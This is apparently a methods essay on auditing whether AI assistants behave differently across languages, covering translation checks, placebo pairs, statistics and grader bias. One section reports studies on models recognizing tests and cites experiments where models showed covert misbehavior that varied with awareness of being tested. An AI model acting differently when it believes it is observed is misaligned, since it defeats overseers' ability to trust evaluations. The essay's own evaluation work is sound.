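Back-translation catches some changes in meaning. *LLMs and Cultural Values* includes a survey item on whether "having casual sex" is justifiable. When the researchers translated the official German version back into English, they got "sexual intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships". The Arabic version became sex outside a formal or marital relationship. Someone could approve of one of these and not the other, so a difference between German and Arabic answers might come from the translations.

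Back-translation is unreliable as the only check. Behr's *Assessing the use of back translation* (2017) compared the back-translations for a European survey with native speakers' checks of the translations themselves. Back-translation found some problems but missed many others and raised false alarms. When other people compared the same back-translations with the originals, they did not flag the same faults.

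A translation can pass a back-translation check and still be more formal than the original. Suppose the tester had asked one translator for a literal Hindi version of "Please review my business plan". The result might be *Kripya meri vyavsayik yojana ki samiksha karen*, which translates back to the same English sentence. But the Hindi sounds like official correspondence. Many Hindi speakers would use the English words "business plan", and *samiksha* suggests a formal review. If the model answered with a formal list of weaknesses, the tester could conclude that it is less warm in Hindi, even if it would have answered an equally formal English letter the same way.

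A checker who knows only English might wrongly reject the natural ending *dekhkar bataiye, kaisa laga*, because a literal back-translation would be "having looked, tell, how did it seem".

Native speakers need to read each request without seeing the other versions. They should rate its naturalness and formality separately, and guess the writer's age, education and country. If readers of the Hindi version imagine an elderly official and readers of the English version imagine a student, the social signals don't match. Mehta and colleagues found that annotators agreed well when classifying prompts by politeness, with an average Cohen's κ of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

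Agreement within each language doesn't make the ratings comparable between languages, since Hindi readers may use "4 out of 5 for formality" differently from Russian ones. If readers rate the test requests mixed with real messages in each language, the tester can see whether each version is about as formal as a typical message from that language's users. Readers may also overlook translationese, so it helps to have a native speaker write some versions without a source text. Valentini and colleagues asked German and Spanish speakers to memorize the task and then describe it in their own words, and testers could do the same with their list of facts.

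### Placebo pairs

Two teams of translators, however careful, would word the same request somewhat differently, and the model might answer differently as a result. A *placebo pair*, which is two versions of a request in the same language, measures this. Any difference between the answers comes from wording and chance. Sending the identical text repeatedly would measure chance alone.

In the lunch example, the tester could commission a second English version and a second Russian version from translators who have not seen the first ones, and have a Hindi speaker write a second Hindi version from the list of facts. The two drafts from the original translators won't do, because the team has already merged them. Suppose that the average warmth scores, out of 10, are:

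| | First version | Second version | Placebo difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.2 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| Hindi | 6.9 | 6.1 | 0.8 |

The gap between Hindi and English averages 1.1 points, but it ranges from 0.5 to 1.7 depending on which versions the tester compares. One business plan is too little evidence for a difference of this size. Over many requests, accidental differences in wording tend to cancel out, so the tester can see whether the average gap between languages is larger than wording alone would produce.

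Translationese doesn't cancel out in this way if every Hindi prompt is a translation. Two translations from English may agree closely because they share a fault. To detect it, the placebo pair should include one Hindi version translated from English and one written by a native writer.

Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, used placebo pairs to study the reasoning that models write before answering. They tested six models in seven languages, including Hindi and Russian. In every case they tested, the reasoning was more alike for two English paraphrases of a question than for the English question and its translations. But their placebo pairs were only in English, and models could be more sensitive to wording in Hindi, so an audit needs placebo pairs in every language.

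A paraphrase can also change the meaning. *Apples to Apples* (2026), a paper on comparing how well models predict text in different languages, points out that paraphrases are rarely fully equivalent and that a translation may be closer to the original than a paraphrase. A large placebo difference could therefore mean that the second version was a slightly different request, so native readers need to check placebo pairs in the same way as the translations.

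### How much a different translation matters

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) measured how much a result can depend on the translation. The study used the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on a left-right economic axis and a libertarian-authoritarian social axis. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large) rated their agreement with each statement in English, Spanish and French, four times per language, with a separate conversation for each rating.

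The researchers first used the official version of the questionnaires in each language. They then replaced the Spanish and French versions with new translations from DeepL, a machine-translation service. DeepL's wording differed from the official version in 55 of the 62 Spanish statements. Finally, they reworded the official questionnaires in all three languages by using DeepL to translate them into German and back.

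The models' average answers to individual statements were similar under the official and DeepL translations. The correlations were mostly between 0.93 and 0.97, and the main exception was GPT-3.5 in French, at 0.83. Correlations between the official and reworded versions ranged from 0.79 to 0.97.

Five models, two axes and three pairs of languages gave 30 possible shifts between languages. Thirteen were clear under the official versions, meaning that an interval of at least 90% excluded zero when the researchers resampled the statements. Of those 13, 12 kept their direction and remained clear with the DeepL translations, and 11 did so with the rewording. The table shows some of the shifts, in points on the Political Compass. Positive numbers mean the model was further right or more authoritarian in the first language, and a dagger marks a clear shift.

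| Model, axis and comparison | Official | DeepL | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, social, French minus English | +4.18† | +3.49† | +3.82† |
| GPT-4o, social, French minus English | −2.41† | −2.00† | −2.42† |
| Mistral Large, social, Spanish minus English | −1.21† | −1.32† | −1.23† |
| Mistral Large, economic, Spanish minus English | −1.72† | −1.19 | −1.56† |
| GPT-5.2, economic, French minus English | −1.72† | −1.63† | −3.06† |
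| GPT-3.5, economic, Spanish minus English | +2.13† | +2.66† | −0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5, economic, Spanish minus English | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47† |
| Qwen-2.5, economic, Spanish minus French | −0.31 | +1.06† | −0.97 |

The first three shifts barely depended on the version. GPT-3.5 was much more authoritarian in French than in English, while GPT-4o was more libertarian in French and Mistral Large was more libertarian in Spanish. The economic results were less stable. GPT-3.5's move to the right in Spanish disappeared after the rewording, GPT-5.2's move to the left in French nearly doubled, and Qwen-2.5's difference between Spanish and French changed sign twice.

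Much of the instability probably came from the English text. Rewording the English questionnaire moved four of the five models to the right on the economic axis, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Under the official versions, Spanish and English results differed on that axis by an average of only 0.8 points, ignoring direction. A placebo difference can therefore be larger than the language difference under study. Levy Yeyati and colleagues caution that they collected the two sets of English answers in separate sessions, so wording may not explain all of the movement.

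The high correlations did not reveal this problem because a correlation measures whether the same statements get relatively high or low agreement in both versions. If every answer moved by the same amount, the model's average position would change but the correlation would still be perfect. A tester auditing warmth needs to compare average scores as well as correlations.

Outright changes in meaning seem to have mattered less than subtle ones. Before looking at the answers, the researchers identified ten statements whose meaning differed between the English and official Spanish versions. These made up 16% of the questionnaire and accounted for 17% of the total Spanish–English differences on the economic axis and 22% on the social axis. Removing them did not change the direction of any clear shift.

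The choice of questions also mattered. With a second political questionnaire, GPT-3.5 no longer moved to the right in Spanish, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen-2.5 moved clearly to the left on the economic axis. The study covers only three European languages, and DeepL translated from the English text, so it can't show how much the results would change with questions first written in Spanish or French. Still, it gives good reason to distrust a language difference found with only one translation of one set of questions.

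### Varying the plan and freezing the set

Each request also needs a stronger and a weaker version, for the same reason that an audit of refusals has to vary how dangerous the request is. In the lunch example, the tester can double the monthly cost of the kitchen and delivery. The sisters or siblings would then have to sell 46 lunches a day to cover their costs, but they expect to sell only 40. Changing only this number makes the plan worse by the same proportion in every language.

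With three languages, two wordings and two levels of quality, each request has 12 versions, so 60 requests have 720. A smaller study could use second wordings for only some requests, as long as those requests include every language and source.

The last step is to freeze the set of requests before sending any to the model under study. Otherwise, a tester who expects warmer answers in Hindi might see a cold one, blame the Hindi wording and revise it, but leave an equally awkward Russian version alone because its answer looked right. The tester should save a dated copy of every version, along with the translators' notes, the native speakers' ratings and the rules for excluding a request. If someone finds a translation error after the test has started, the tester can report the results with and without that request.

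## Running paired audits across languages and what they have found

After freezing the requests, the tester sends every version to the model several times and compares the scores across language versions of the same request. The comparison is fair only if the language is the only thing that changes between versions, but the company that runs the model controls some of the other conditions.

### Holding everything else fixed

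Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and got opposite results on whether harmful or helpful behavior was more common in long conversations. If a tester sent the English requests before such an update and the Hindi ones after it, the change would look like an effect of language. The tester should send all the languages in random order over the same days and record the exact model identifier returned with each answer, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues did.

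The standing instructions, or system prompt, should also be the same in every language, unless the product translates them. Each request should start a new conversation with memory switched off.

Many models can reason step by step before answering, and turning this on or off can change an audit's result. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning off, the model's answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice grew, but with reasoning on, they looked normal until that share reached 90%. A gap between languages could also appear in only one of these settings, so the tester should report whether reasoning was on.

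Setting the temperature to zero makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, but it can also exaggerate a difference between languages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it unless zero is the setting under study. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" 55% of the time in Hindi and 45% of the time in English. At temperature zero it would always give the likelier answer, "yes" in Hindi and "no" in English, so the gap would grow from 10 points to 100.

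### Why more answers do not replace more requests

For each request, the tester averages the scores in each language and subtracts one average from the other. The estimated model effect is the mean of these differences. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate is likely to vary by chance, is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of requests.

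Two things make the differences vary. The true gap is larger for some requests than for others, by a standard deviation τ, and answers to the same text vary by a standard deviation σ. With n requests and K answers to each request in each language:

Standard error = √[(τ² + 2σ²/K) / n]

Collecting more answers raises K, which shrinks only the second term. Suppose that warmth is scored out of 10, that τ is 1 and that σ is 1.5. Three designs with 600 answers per language give:

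| Requests | Answers to each, per language | Standard error | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 0.42 | ±0.82 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.16 | ±0.30 |
| 600 | 1 | 0.10 | ±0.19 |

An audit would probably detect a true gap of half a point with 60 requests but not with six. With six requests, even a million answers to each would leave a margin of 0.80, and the real margin is wider because six differences give only a rough estimate of τ. An analyst who treated the 600 pairs of answers in the first row as independent would get a standard error of 0.10 instead of 0.42.

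The last design is the most precise, but a team would have to translate and check 600 requests. Sixty requests with ten answers each is a sensible compromise. Collecting 100 answers per request instead of 10 would only reduce the margin from 0.30 to 0.26.

Some repetition is still worthwhile. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, chance variation in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On a test of 164 programming problems, pairing the answers and averaging over repeats cut the smallest detectable difference from about 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. Wang compared models rather than languages, so a tester should run a small pilot to estimate τ and σ before choosing K.

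Different versions of one request don't count as extra requests either. The lunch plan's two wordings and two levels of quality give four Hindi–English differences, but all four depend on how the model reacts to that plan. The tester can average them into one number or use *clustered* standard errors, which allow for similarity within a group. In Miller's example of 250 math problems that each appear in several languages, treating all 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, while grouping the versions of each problem gave 1.62.

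The choice of wording and grader also adds uncertainty. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that standard errors ignoring such choices were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones in tests on safety and ideology.

### Many comparisons and null results

An audit of 20 languages involves 190 pairwise comparisons. Even if the assistant behaved the same in every language, about nine or ten comparisons would show a statistically significant difference at the usual 0.05 level by chance.

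Suppose five comparisons have p-values of 0.004, 0.013, 0.028, 0.035 and 0.20. Without correction, four pass at the 0.05 level. The Holm correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first failure. The second value, 0.013, is just above its threshold of 0.0125, so only one result survives. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction uses thresholds of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 and keeps everything up to the largest p-value that passes, so four survive. Holm suits a few planned tests because it limits the chance of even one false finding, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits a broad search because it limits the expected share of findings that are false. Either correction has to cover every comparison the tester ran. The software package *evalci* (2026) does this automatically, so users can't correct only the comparisons that looked interesting.

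A result that isn't significant does not show that an assistant behaves the same in two languages, because the audit may have been too small to detect a difference. To show that any difference is too small to matter, the tester needs an *equivalence test*. The tester chooses in advance the smallest gap that would matter, say half a point of warmth, and checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within half a point of zero. If the estimated gap is 0.1, the design with 60 requests gives an interval from −0.16 to +0.36, which rules out a gap that matters. With six requests, the interval runs from −0.59 to +0.79, so the result is inconclusive.

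Kaplan also recommends testing the measurement method by comparing two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. An auditor comparing languages could send the English requests twice, label one set of answers "Hindi" and run the whole analysis on the two sets.

### An audit of hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used most of these methods in a large audit of names. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalized some minority groups when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

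The audit used 12 profiles in each field, each submitted under 40 different names that suggested the applicant's race and gender. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in groups of four. Including the extra checks, the audit took 40,726 requests.

None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. In hiring, the comparison closest to significance was a small ratings advantage for Black applicants (0.047 points, 95% interval 0.002 to 0.092). This was about half the advantage found in the earlier charity study, and an equivalence test narrowly ruled out an advantage as large as that one.

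The hiring rankings were at first too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one reported in the charity study. The researchers ruled it out after collecting many more rankings. They could not rule out such a penalty in lending or triage, so for rankings the finding of "no reversal" is firm only in hiring.

To find out what the audit could detect, they also planted artificial disparities of known size in the triage rankings:

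| Planted disparity | Estimate from the audit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The audit clearly detected the two larger disparities but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero, and the disputed effects are about as small. A language auditor could run a similar test by generating a few of the Hindi answers with an added instruction to be encouraging, then checking whether the analysis detects the extra warmth.

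The order of the applications mattered at least as much as the names. The first candidate in a list gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between the two effects was not statistically clear, so order and demographics may matter equally. An audit that sends each language separately has no order effect between languages, but order still affects a request that asks the model to choose between two plans. Each request should list the plans in the same order in every language, and half the requests should reverse that order.

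### How a gap of −0.32 became −0.01

As a check, Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions for part of the hiring test, and the new wording seemed to turn the small advantage for Black applicants into a disadvantage of 0.32. But because of how they had assigned names, Black and white names no longer appeared on the same applications. The applications that now had Black names had already been rated lower under the original wording, averaging 2.96 out of 5, compared with 3.39 for those that now had white names. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect of the rewording fell to −0.01. They repeated the test with names balanced across applications and again found almost no effect.

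This is the user-population effect on a small scale, and the same mistake could easily occur in a language audit. Suppose an audit has 30 requests for feedback and 30 for emotional support. In both languages, the model gives warm answers to 40% of the feedback requests and 80% of the emotional support requests. Native speakers reject 15 of the Hindi feedback requests as badly translated, and the tester drops them but keeps the English versions. The Hindi set now gets warm answers 67% of the time and the English set 60%, although the model treats both languages alike. When a request fails in one language, the tester has to remove it from all of them, as happened with the blocked question in the Norwegian experiment.

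### When the model recognizes a test

Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. Given one of each at random, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

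It is less clear how often recognizing a test changes what a model does. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehavior, while prompting it to think about being tested reduced misbehavior. But Kaplan cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

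The concern is *ecological validity*, or whether behavior in the test matches behavior in ordinary use. Testing can distort a comparison of languages if the model recognizes tests more often in one language, whereas a change that affected every language equally would cancel out. Suppose that recognizing a test raises the chance of a warm answer by 10 percentage points, and that the model recognizes 80% of the English requests but only 30% of the Hindi ones. Warm answers would then be 5 points less common in the Hindi test, even if the model treated real users of both languages identically. Stiff translations could have the opposite effect by making the Hindi requests look more artificial.

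Vohra and Ravikiran found that models were much more likely to describe a request as a fairness test when it showed several applications together. When four identical applications appeared side by side under different names, models ranked them equal every time and, when asked an open question about the purpose, described 89% of these requests as fairness or bias tests. They described none of the single applications that way, which is encouraging for language audits, where the model sees only one version at a time. However, when a multiple-choice question offered "a test of fairness" as an option, models chose it for 74% of groups that contained no demographic contrast. A tester who wants to compare how often models recognize tests in different languages should therefore ask an open question and include some real messages for comparison.

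### Large gaps on the war in Ukraine

The comparison covering the most languages so far is about politics. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine. The statements came in ten pairs. In one pair, the first statement was that NATO's expansion bears substantial responsibility for the war, and the second was that Russia's expansionist foreign policy does. Each model scored every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, giving 67,200 scores in total.

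Chupilkin subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, on a scale from −100 to +100. This means that a model that agrees more readily with everything in one language doesn't look biased. Some of the results were:

| Language | Balance (more negative is more pro-Ukrainian) |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
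| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

The models favored Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. When Chupilkin matched languages to countries, the balance correlated with public opinion of Russia in 35 countries (0.57) and with aid to Ukraine from 41 donors (−0.71). The geographical pattern was similar in all three models and barely changed when any one pair of statements was left out.

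Because the statements are fixed, differences between users can't explain these gaps. The gaps must come from something about the text in each language, but not necessarily from the models' political leaning. If a model failed to understand half the statements in Sango and gave them middling scores, a balance of −60 would become −30, which would look like sympathy for Russia. Poor comprehension could explain part of the pattern in languages with little training text. It can't easily explain the gap between Ukrainian and Russian, because the Russian score is closer to zero even though there is more Russian text on the web. The same is true of the gap between Swedish and Mandarin.

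Translation is a more serious weakness. The statements were first written in English. Chupilkin used only automated checks on the translations and acknowledges that these do not establish that the statements mean the same thing in each language. Words such as "justified" or "legitimate" could easily be stronger in one language than in another. The study also covers only ten topics, which Chupilkin did not choose at random from everything people ask about the war. The study is good evidence that the language of a political statement changes these models' scores, but weaker evidence about the size of the change in any one language.

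Chupilkin suggests that each language's training text reflects its speakers' view of the war, but does not examine any training data. Research on China makes this more plausible. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Fortune* that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, were friendlier to Beijing when asked in Chinese. Osmonbekov also reports that a study in *Nature* found evidence that Chinese state-controlled media enters training data and can influence what models say about China.

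### Few gaps between European languages

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, reached almost the opposite result. They tested models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian on 239 statements from European voting advice websites, which help people find the party closest to their views. They began with 15 models and kept the six whose answers were reasonably stable when the prompt changed.

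Overall, none of the other four languages differed significantly from English. The main exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian. Weeber and colleagues then trained two of the models to lean left or right, using only English party manifestos, and the models' opinions shifted in all five languages. This suggests the gaps are small because these models largely share their political opinions between languages.

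The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The five languages come from countries with fairly similar politics, while Chupilkin's largest gaps are between languages whose speakers are on different sides of a war. The answer formats also differed. The models in Chupilkin's study leaned toward Ukraine in both Ukrainian and Russian, so "agree" or "disagree" answers could have hidden much of a gap that showed up on a finer scale. The six models are small or old, the best known being GPT-3.5, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

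Weeber and colleagues found no significant overall difference, but this does not show that any difference is small. Keeping only the models with stable answers may also have favored models that are stable across languages. Still, 239 statements are a much broader sample than twenty, and the result is a good reason not to assume that changing the language always changes a model's opinions.

### English and Chinese

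In the best-known comparison of two languages, Lu, Song and Zhang gave GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, a series of psychological measures and collected 100 responses to each in English and in Chinese, according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025). In Chinese, both models put more weight on relationships and group harmony, and paid more attention to context when explaining people's behavior. They were also more likely to recommend an insurance slogan about "your family's future" over one about "your future".

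Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, object that the original study used only 4 to 12 items per task. Collecting a hundred responses to each item measures those items precisely, but gives little evidence about whether other items would produce the same result. Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 items for each of their four main experiments and tested eight models. They found no overall effect of language, only effects in particular models and tasks. GPT's responses, for example, differed by language in two of the four experiments.

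Sun and Wang's replication also has problems. They had to write new items because the originals were not public, and they set the temperature to zero. In one experiment, they told the models to respond as "an average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu, Song and Zhang had already found that a similar instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so this experiment was likely to find little difference between the languages even if one existed. The original study therefore shows a model effect on a small set of questions. Sun and Wang give good reason to doubt that it extends to a general "cultural tendency", but they did not show that no such tendency exists.

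The translation of a single word can be enough to create a gap between English and Chinese results. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* reports an audit of seven models. On average, the models rated humans as more emotionally perceptive than AI in English but not in Chinese, although the English figure comes from only six of them. The Chinese phrase, *shàn jiě rén yì*, is closer to being considerate of others than to being sensitive to emotions, so the models may have answered a different question. They also rated humans as having more intrinsic worth than AI, and this gap was smaller in Chinese as well. A back-translation check had found the wording for intrinsic worth equivalent, so a model effect is more likely in that case.

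### Everyday advice

Political statements and psychological scales are unlike most of what people send to an assistant. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* comes closer to ordinary use, with 600 questions from an internet forum about problems with friends, family, partners and colleagues. Eight models had to choose between confronting the problem, stepping back from it and finding a less direct approach, such as mediation or compromise. In English, they chose confrontation for 34.1% of the questions and the less direct approach for 52.0%. In the other 12 languages, they chose confrontation for 28.8% and the less direct approach for 57.6%.

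The significance tests treated the answers as independent, although the same 600 questions were used for every language and model. The 5.3-point gap would probably still be significant if the tests clustered answers by question. Even if the gap had a standard deviation of 40 points across questions, its standard error would be only about 1.6 points.

A harder problem is that every question was originally written in English and machine-translated into the other languages. If translated text made models more cautious regardless of the language, the average over 12 languages would show this kind of shift. The averages also describe the model effect for questions English speakers asked, which could differ from the effect for questions people write in Korean or Arabic.

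When the researchers left the question in English and told the model to answer as a native speaker of the other language, confrontation fell only to 32.3%. Most of the shift therefore seems to depend on the text being in another language, or being a translation, and not just on the persona the model was told to adopt.

### Differences inside the model

Researchers can also look for a model effect in a model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, without scoring its final answers for warmth or opinion. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) compared the average activations of Qwen3-32B, an open model, when it answered questions as an ordinary assistant with those when it played a character, such as a hacker or a shaman. The difference between the two averages is a direction that roughly represents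 "being the assistant".

They calculated this direction in each of 31 languages and compared it with the English one using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The results ranged from 0.378 in Swahili to 0.911 in Spanish. The similarity between two separate runs was 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili, so chance explains little of the difference between the languages.

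Languages with more text on the web generally had directions closer to the English one. Chinese was an exception at 0.621, even though it is one of the best-represented languages and Qwen's developer is Chinese. In languages with less text, the model's ordinary state was also nearer to the role-playing end, as if it were less firmly in the assistant role.

This is evidence of a model effect in the strict sense, since the questions were the same and no users were involved. But it doesn't show that the assistant is warmer or colder in any language, because two different internal directions could lead to similar answers. The researchers relied on unchecked machine translations and on a grader to decide when the model was fully in character. The grader rated 82% of responses as in character in the best-represented languages but only 38% in the least represented, so the averages for the least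 represented languages rest on fewer and perhaps less typical responses. The main trends held when the researchers used all the responses, and also appeared in two other models.

Yoo and colleagues cite a study that found more similarity between languages. In it, the direction in a model's activations linked to refusing requests was nearly parallel across 14 languages. A model might therefore refuse in much the same way in every language while its manner as an assistant varies, so an audit that found no gap in refusals would be little evidence about warmth.

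## Scoring answers on the same scale in every language

Adjusted logs and paired audits both need a grader to turn answers into scores, and both give wrong results if the grader applies a different standard in each language. Suppose an assistant behaves identically in languages A and B, and native readers would call half of its answers warm in each. In B, even a curt letter opens with thanks and closes with good wishes, so the assistant's plainest answers do too. The grader recognizes 90% of the warm answers in both languages, but these polite formulas make it mistake far more of B's plain answers for warm ones:

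| Language | Warm, according to native readers | Warm answers labeled warm | Plain answers labeled warm | Warm rate from the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% |

The 15-point gap comes entirely from the grader. Adjusting a log for the kind of request won't remove the gap if the formulas appear in answers to every kind of request. In a paired audit, it would show up as a model effect. Placebo pairs won't reveal the grader's error either, because both versions in B get the same inflated scores.

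### What a common scale requires

Psychologists call the missing property *measurement invariance*. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, gives the standard definition: at the same level of the underlying trait, scores have the same distribution in every group. Here the trait is an answer's warmth and the groups are languages, so equally warm answers should be equally likely to get any given score, whatever their language.

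A simple model of a grader is:

Score = a + b × warmth + noise

Full invariance requires a, b and the noise to be the same in every language. A weaker form, called metric invariance, requires only the same b. If a is one point higher in Hindi than in English, a tester can still compare two Hindi answers with each other, because the extra point cancels out. A comparison between a Hindi answer and an English one would be off by one point.

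A single item on a scale can also fail. *Differential item functioning* occurs when groups tend to score differently on an item even at the same level of the trait. Suppose the grader scores five signs of warmth separately, one of which is "thanks the user", and nearly every answer in B does this whether or not it is warm. The tester could detect the problem by comparing answers from A and B that match on the other four signs to see whether those from B still get more credit for thanks.

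This works only if the grader scores the other four signs the same way in both languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) points out, for tests of models' abilities, that the classical method has to match groups on the underlying trait, which is hard to define when language itself changes performance. If the grader were too generous in B on all five signs, none would stand out, and the shift would look like real warmth.

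### Identical content, different scores

Graders do shift their scales between languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had four language models grade the same answers from 1 to 5 in English and 22 other languages. Professional translators had translated both the requests and the answers. Average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between the highest and lowest languages. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. Four reward models, which developers train to score answers, showed a similar pattern, with English lowest of all. Two other graders, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B, had gaps of 0.55 to 1.28 points.

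The usual check on a grader measures how often the grader gives the better of two answers in the same language the higher score. This check would miss a shift that affects both answers equally, because the better answer still scores higher. One reward model chose correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But when the researchers applied the same passing score to every language, 23% of the English answers passed and 67% of the Ukrainian ones did.

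Subtracting a fixed amount for each language reduced such differences in pass rates by 61% on average. The rest remained because scores were more spread out in some languages than in others, and because graders favored particular answers in particular languages.

In one study, answers in languages with less text on the web tended to score higher. This may be because graders are more lenient when they are less certain, but uncertainty did not explain the whole effect. Other studies have found lower scores in such languages, so a tester can't take a correction from the literature.

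In Anthropic's comparison, Claude seemed warmest in Hindi and Arabic, which are among the languages that graders score most generously. English was one of the two languages where it seemed most rigorous, and graders score English among the most strictly. This is only weak evidence that grading explains Anthropic's results, because these graders scored overall quality, and a generous grader could credit Claude with more rigor as well as more warmth. It is still a good reason to collect human ratings in those languages.

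### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers have the same problem when people in different countries use a rating scale differently. In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of fictional people that respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. In one example, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did. The order reversed once the researchers compared each person's self-rating with that person's ratings of the vignettes.

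For a language audit, the vignettes are fixed sample answers. The tester writes a cold, a neutral and a warm reply to the lunch-business request in each language, and bilingual readers confirm that the versions are equally warm. The grader then scores them along with the model's real answers. The results, out of 10, might be:

| | Cold sample | Neutral sample | Warm sample | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
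| Language A | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Language B | 4 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

In both languages, the model's average score is a third of the way from the neutral sample to the warm one, so there is no evidence of a difference, even though the average is one point higher in B. The grader scores the cold sample two points higher in B and the other two samples one point higher. Subtracting the average shift of 1.3 points would therefore make the model look slightly less warm in B.

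The method works only if the samples are equally warm in each language and the grader scores them as it scores real answers. Writing equally warm samples is a harder version of the problem of writing equivalent requests. The tester should mix the samples in with the real answers without marking them. Writing several samples at each level helps, since an odd phrase in one could distort the whole scale. The samples in B should include the usual polite formulas, because a reply without them might seem rude to a native reader.

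### Whether graders prefer English

Graders learn mostly from English text, so they might favor English answers. Yin (2026) tested this in *Does the Judge Prefer English?* with 419 items, each with an instruction and two answers, one of which follows the instruction better. GPT-4.1 mini translated every item into Chinese and also wrote a "language-switched" version that mixed Chinese and English. Four graders saw each version with the answers in both orders, and chose the better answer or called a tie. Yin also asked them to compare the better English answer with its Chinese translation, which should normally be a tie. The graders made 13,408 judgments in all.

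| Grader | Accuracy, English / Chinese | Verdicts that changed in Chinese | English verdicts that changed when the order was swapped | Same answer in both languages: English / Chinese preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.8% / 72.8% | 14.4% | 15.0% | 0.7% / 3.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% / 74.3% | 14.2% | 13.6% | 2.6% / 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% / 83.7% | 11.1% | 10.3% | 3.1% / 4.3% |
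| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% / 87.8% | 11.1% | 9.3% | 0.7% / 1.8% |

All four graders were most accurate in English, but none favored English answers. They rated 82–98% of the matched comparisons as ties and chose the Chinese answer more often in the rest.

Between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts changed when the item was in Chinese or in mixed language. Swapping the order of two English answers changed about as many, so many of these verdicts may have been close calls that any disturbance could change. But instability alone can't explain the loss of accuracy, which was statistically significant for every grader. Mixed language also made the graders more sensitive to order. Swapping the answers changed an average of 18.1% of verdicts in mixed language, compared with 12.1% in English.

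Translation errors could explain part of the loss, for example if GPT-4.1 mini accidentally fixed some of the worse answers. When Yin removed 19 items that an automatic check had flagged as suspicious, 9.1–13.8% of verdicts still changed.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) did find a preference for English in *Fairness or Fluency?*, which used a different design. They gave seven graders a right and a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, one in English and the other in another language. When the question was in English, most graders leaned toward the English answer. When the question was in the other language, some still preferred the English answer and others preferred the answer in the language of the question.

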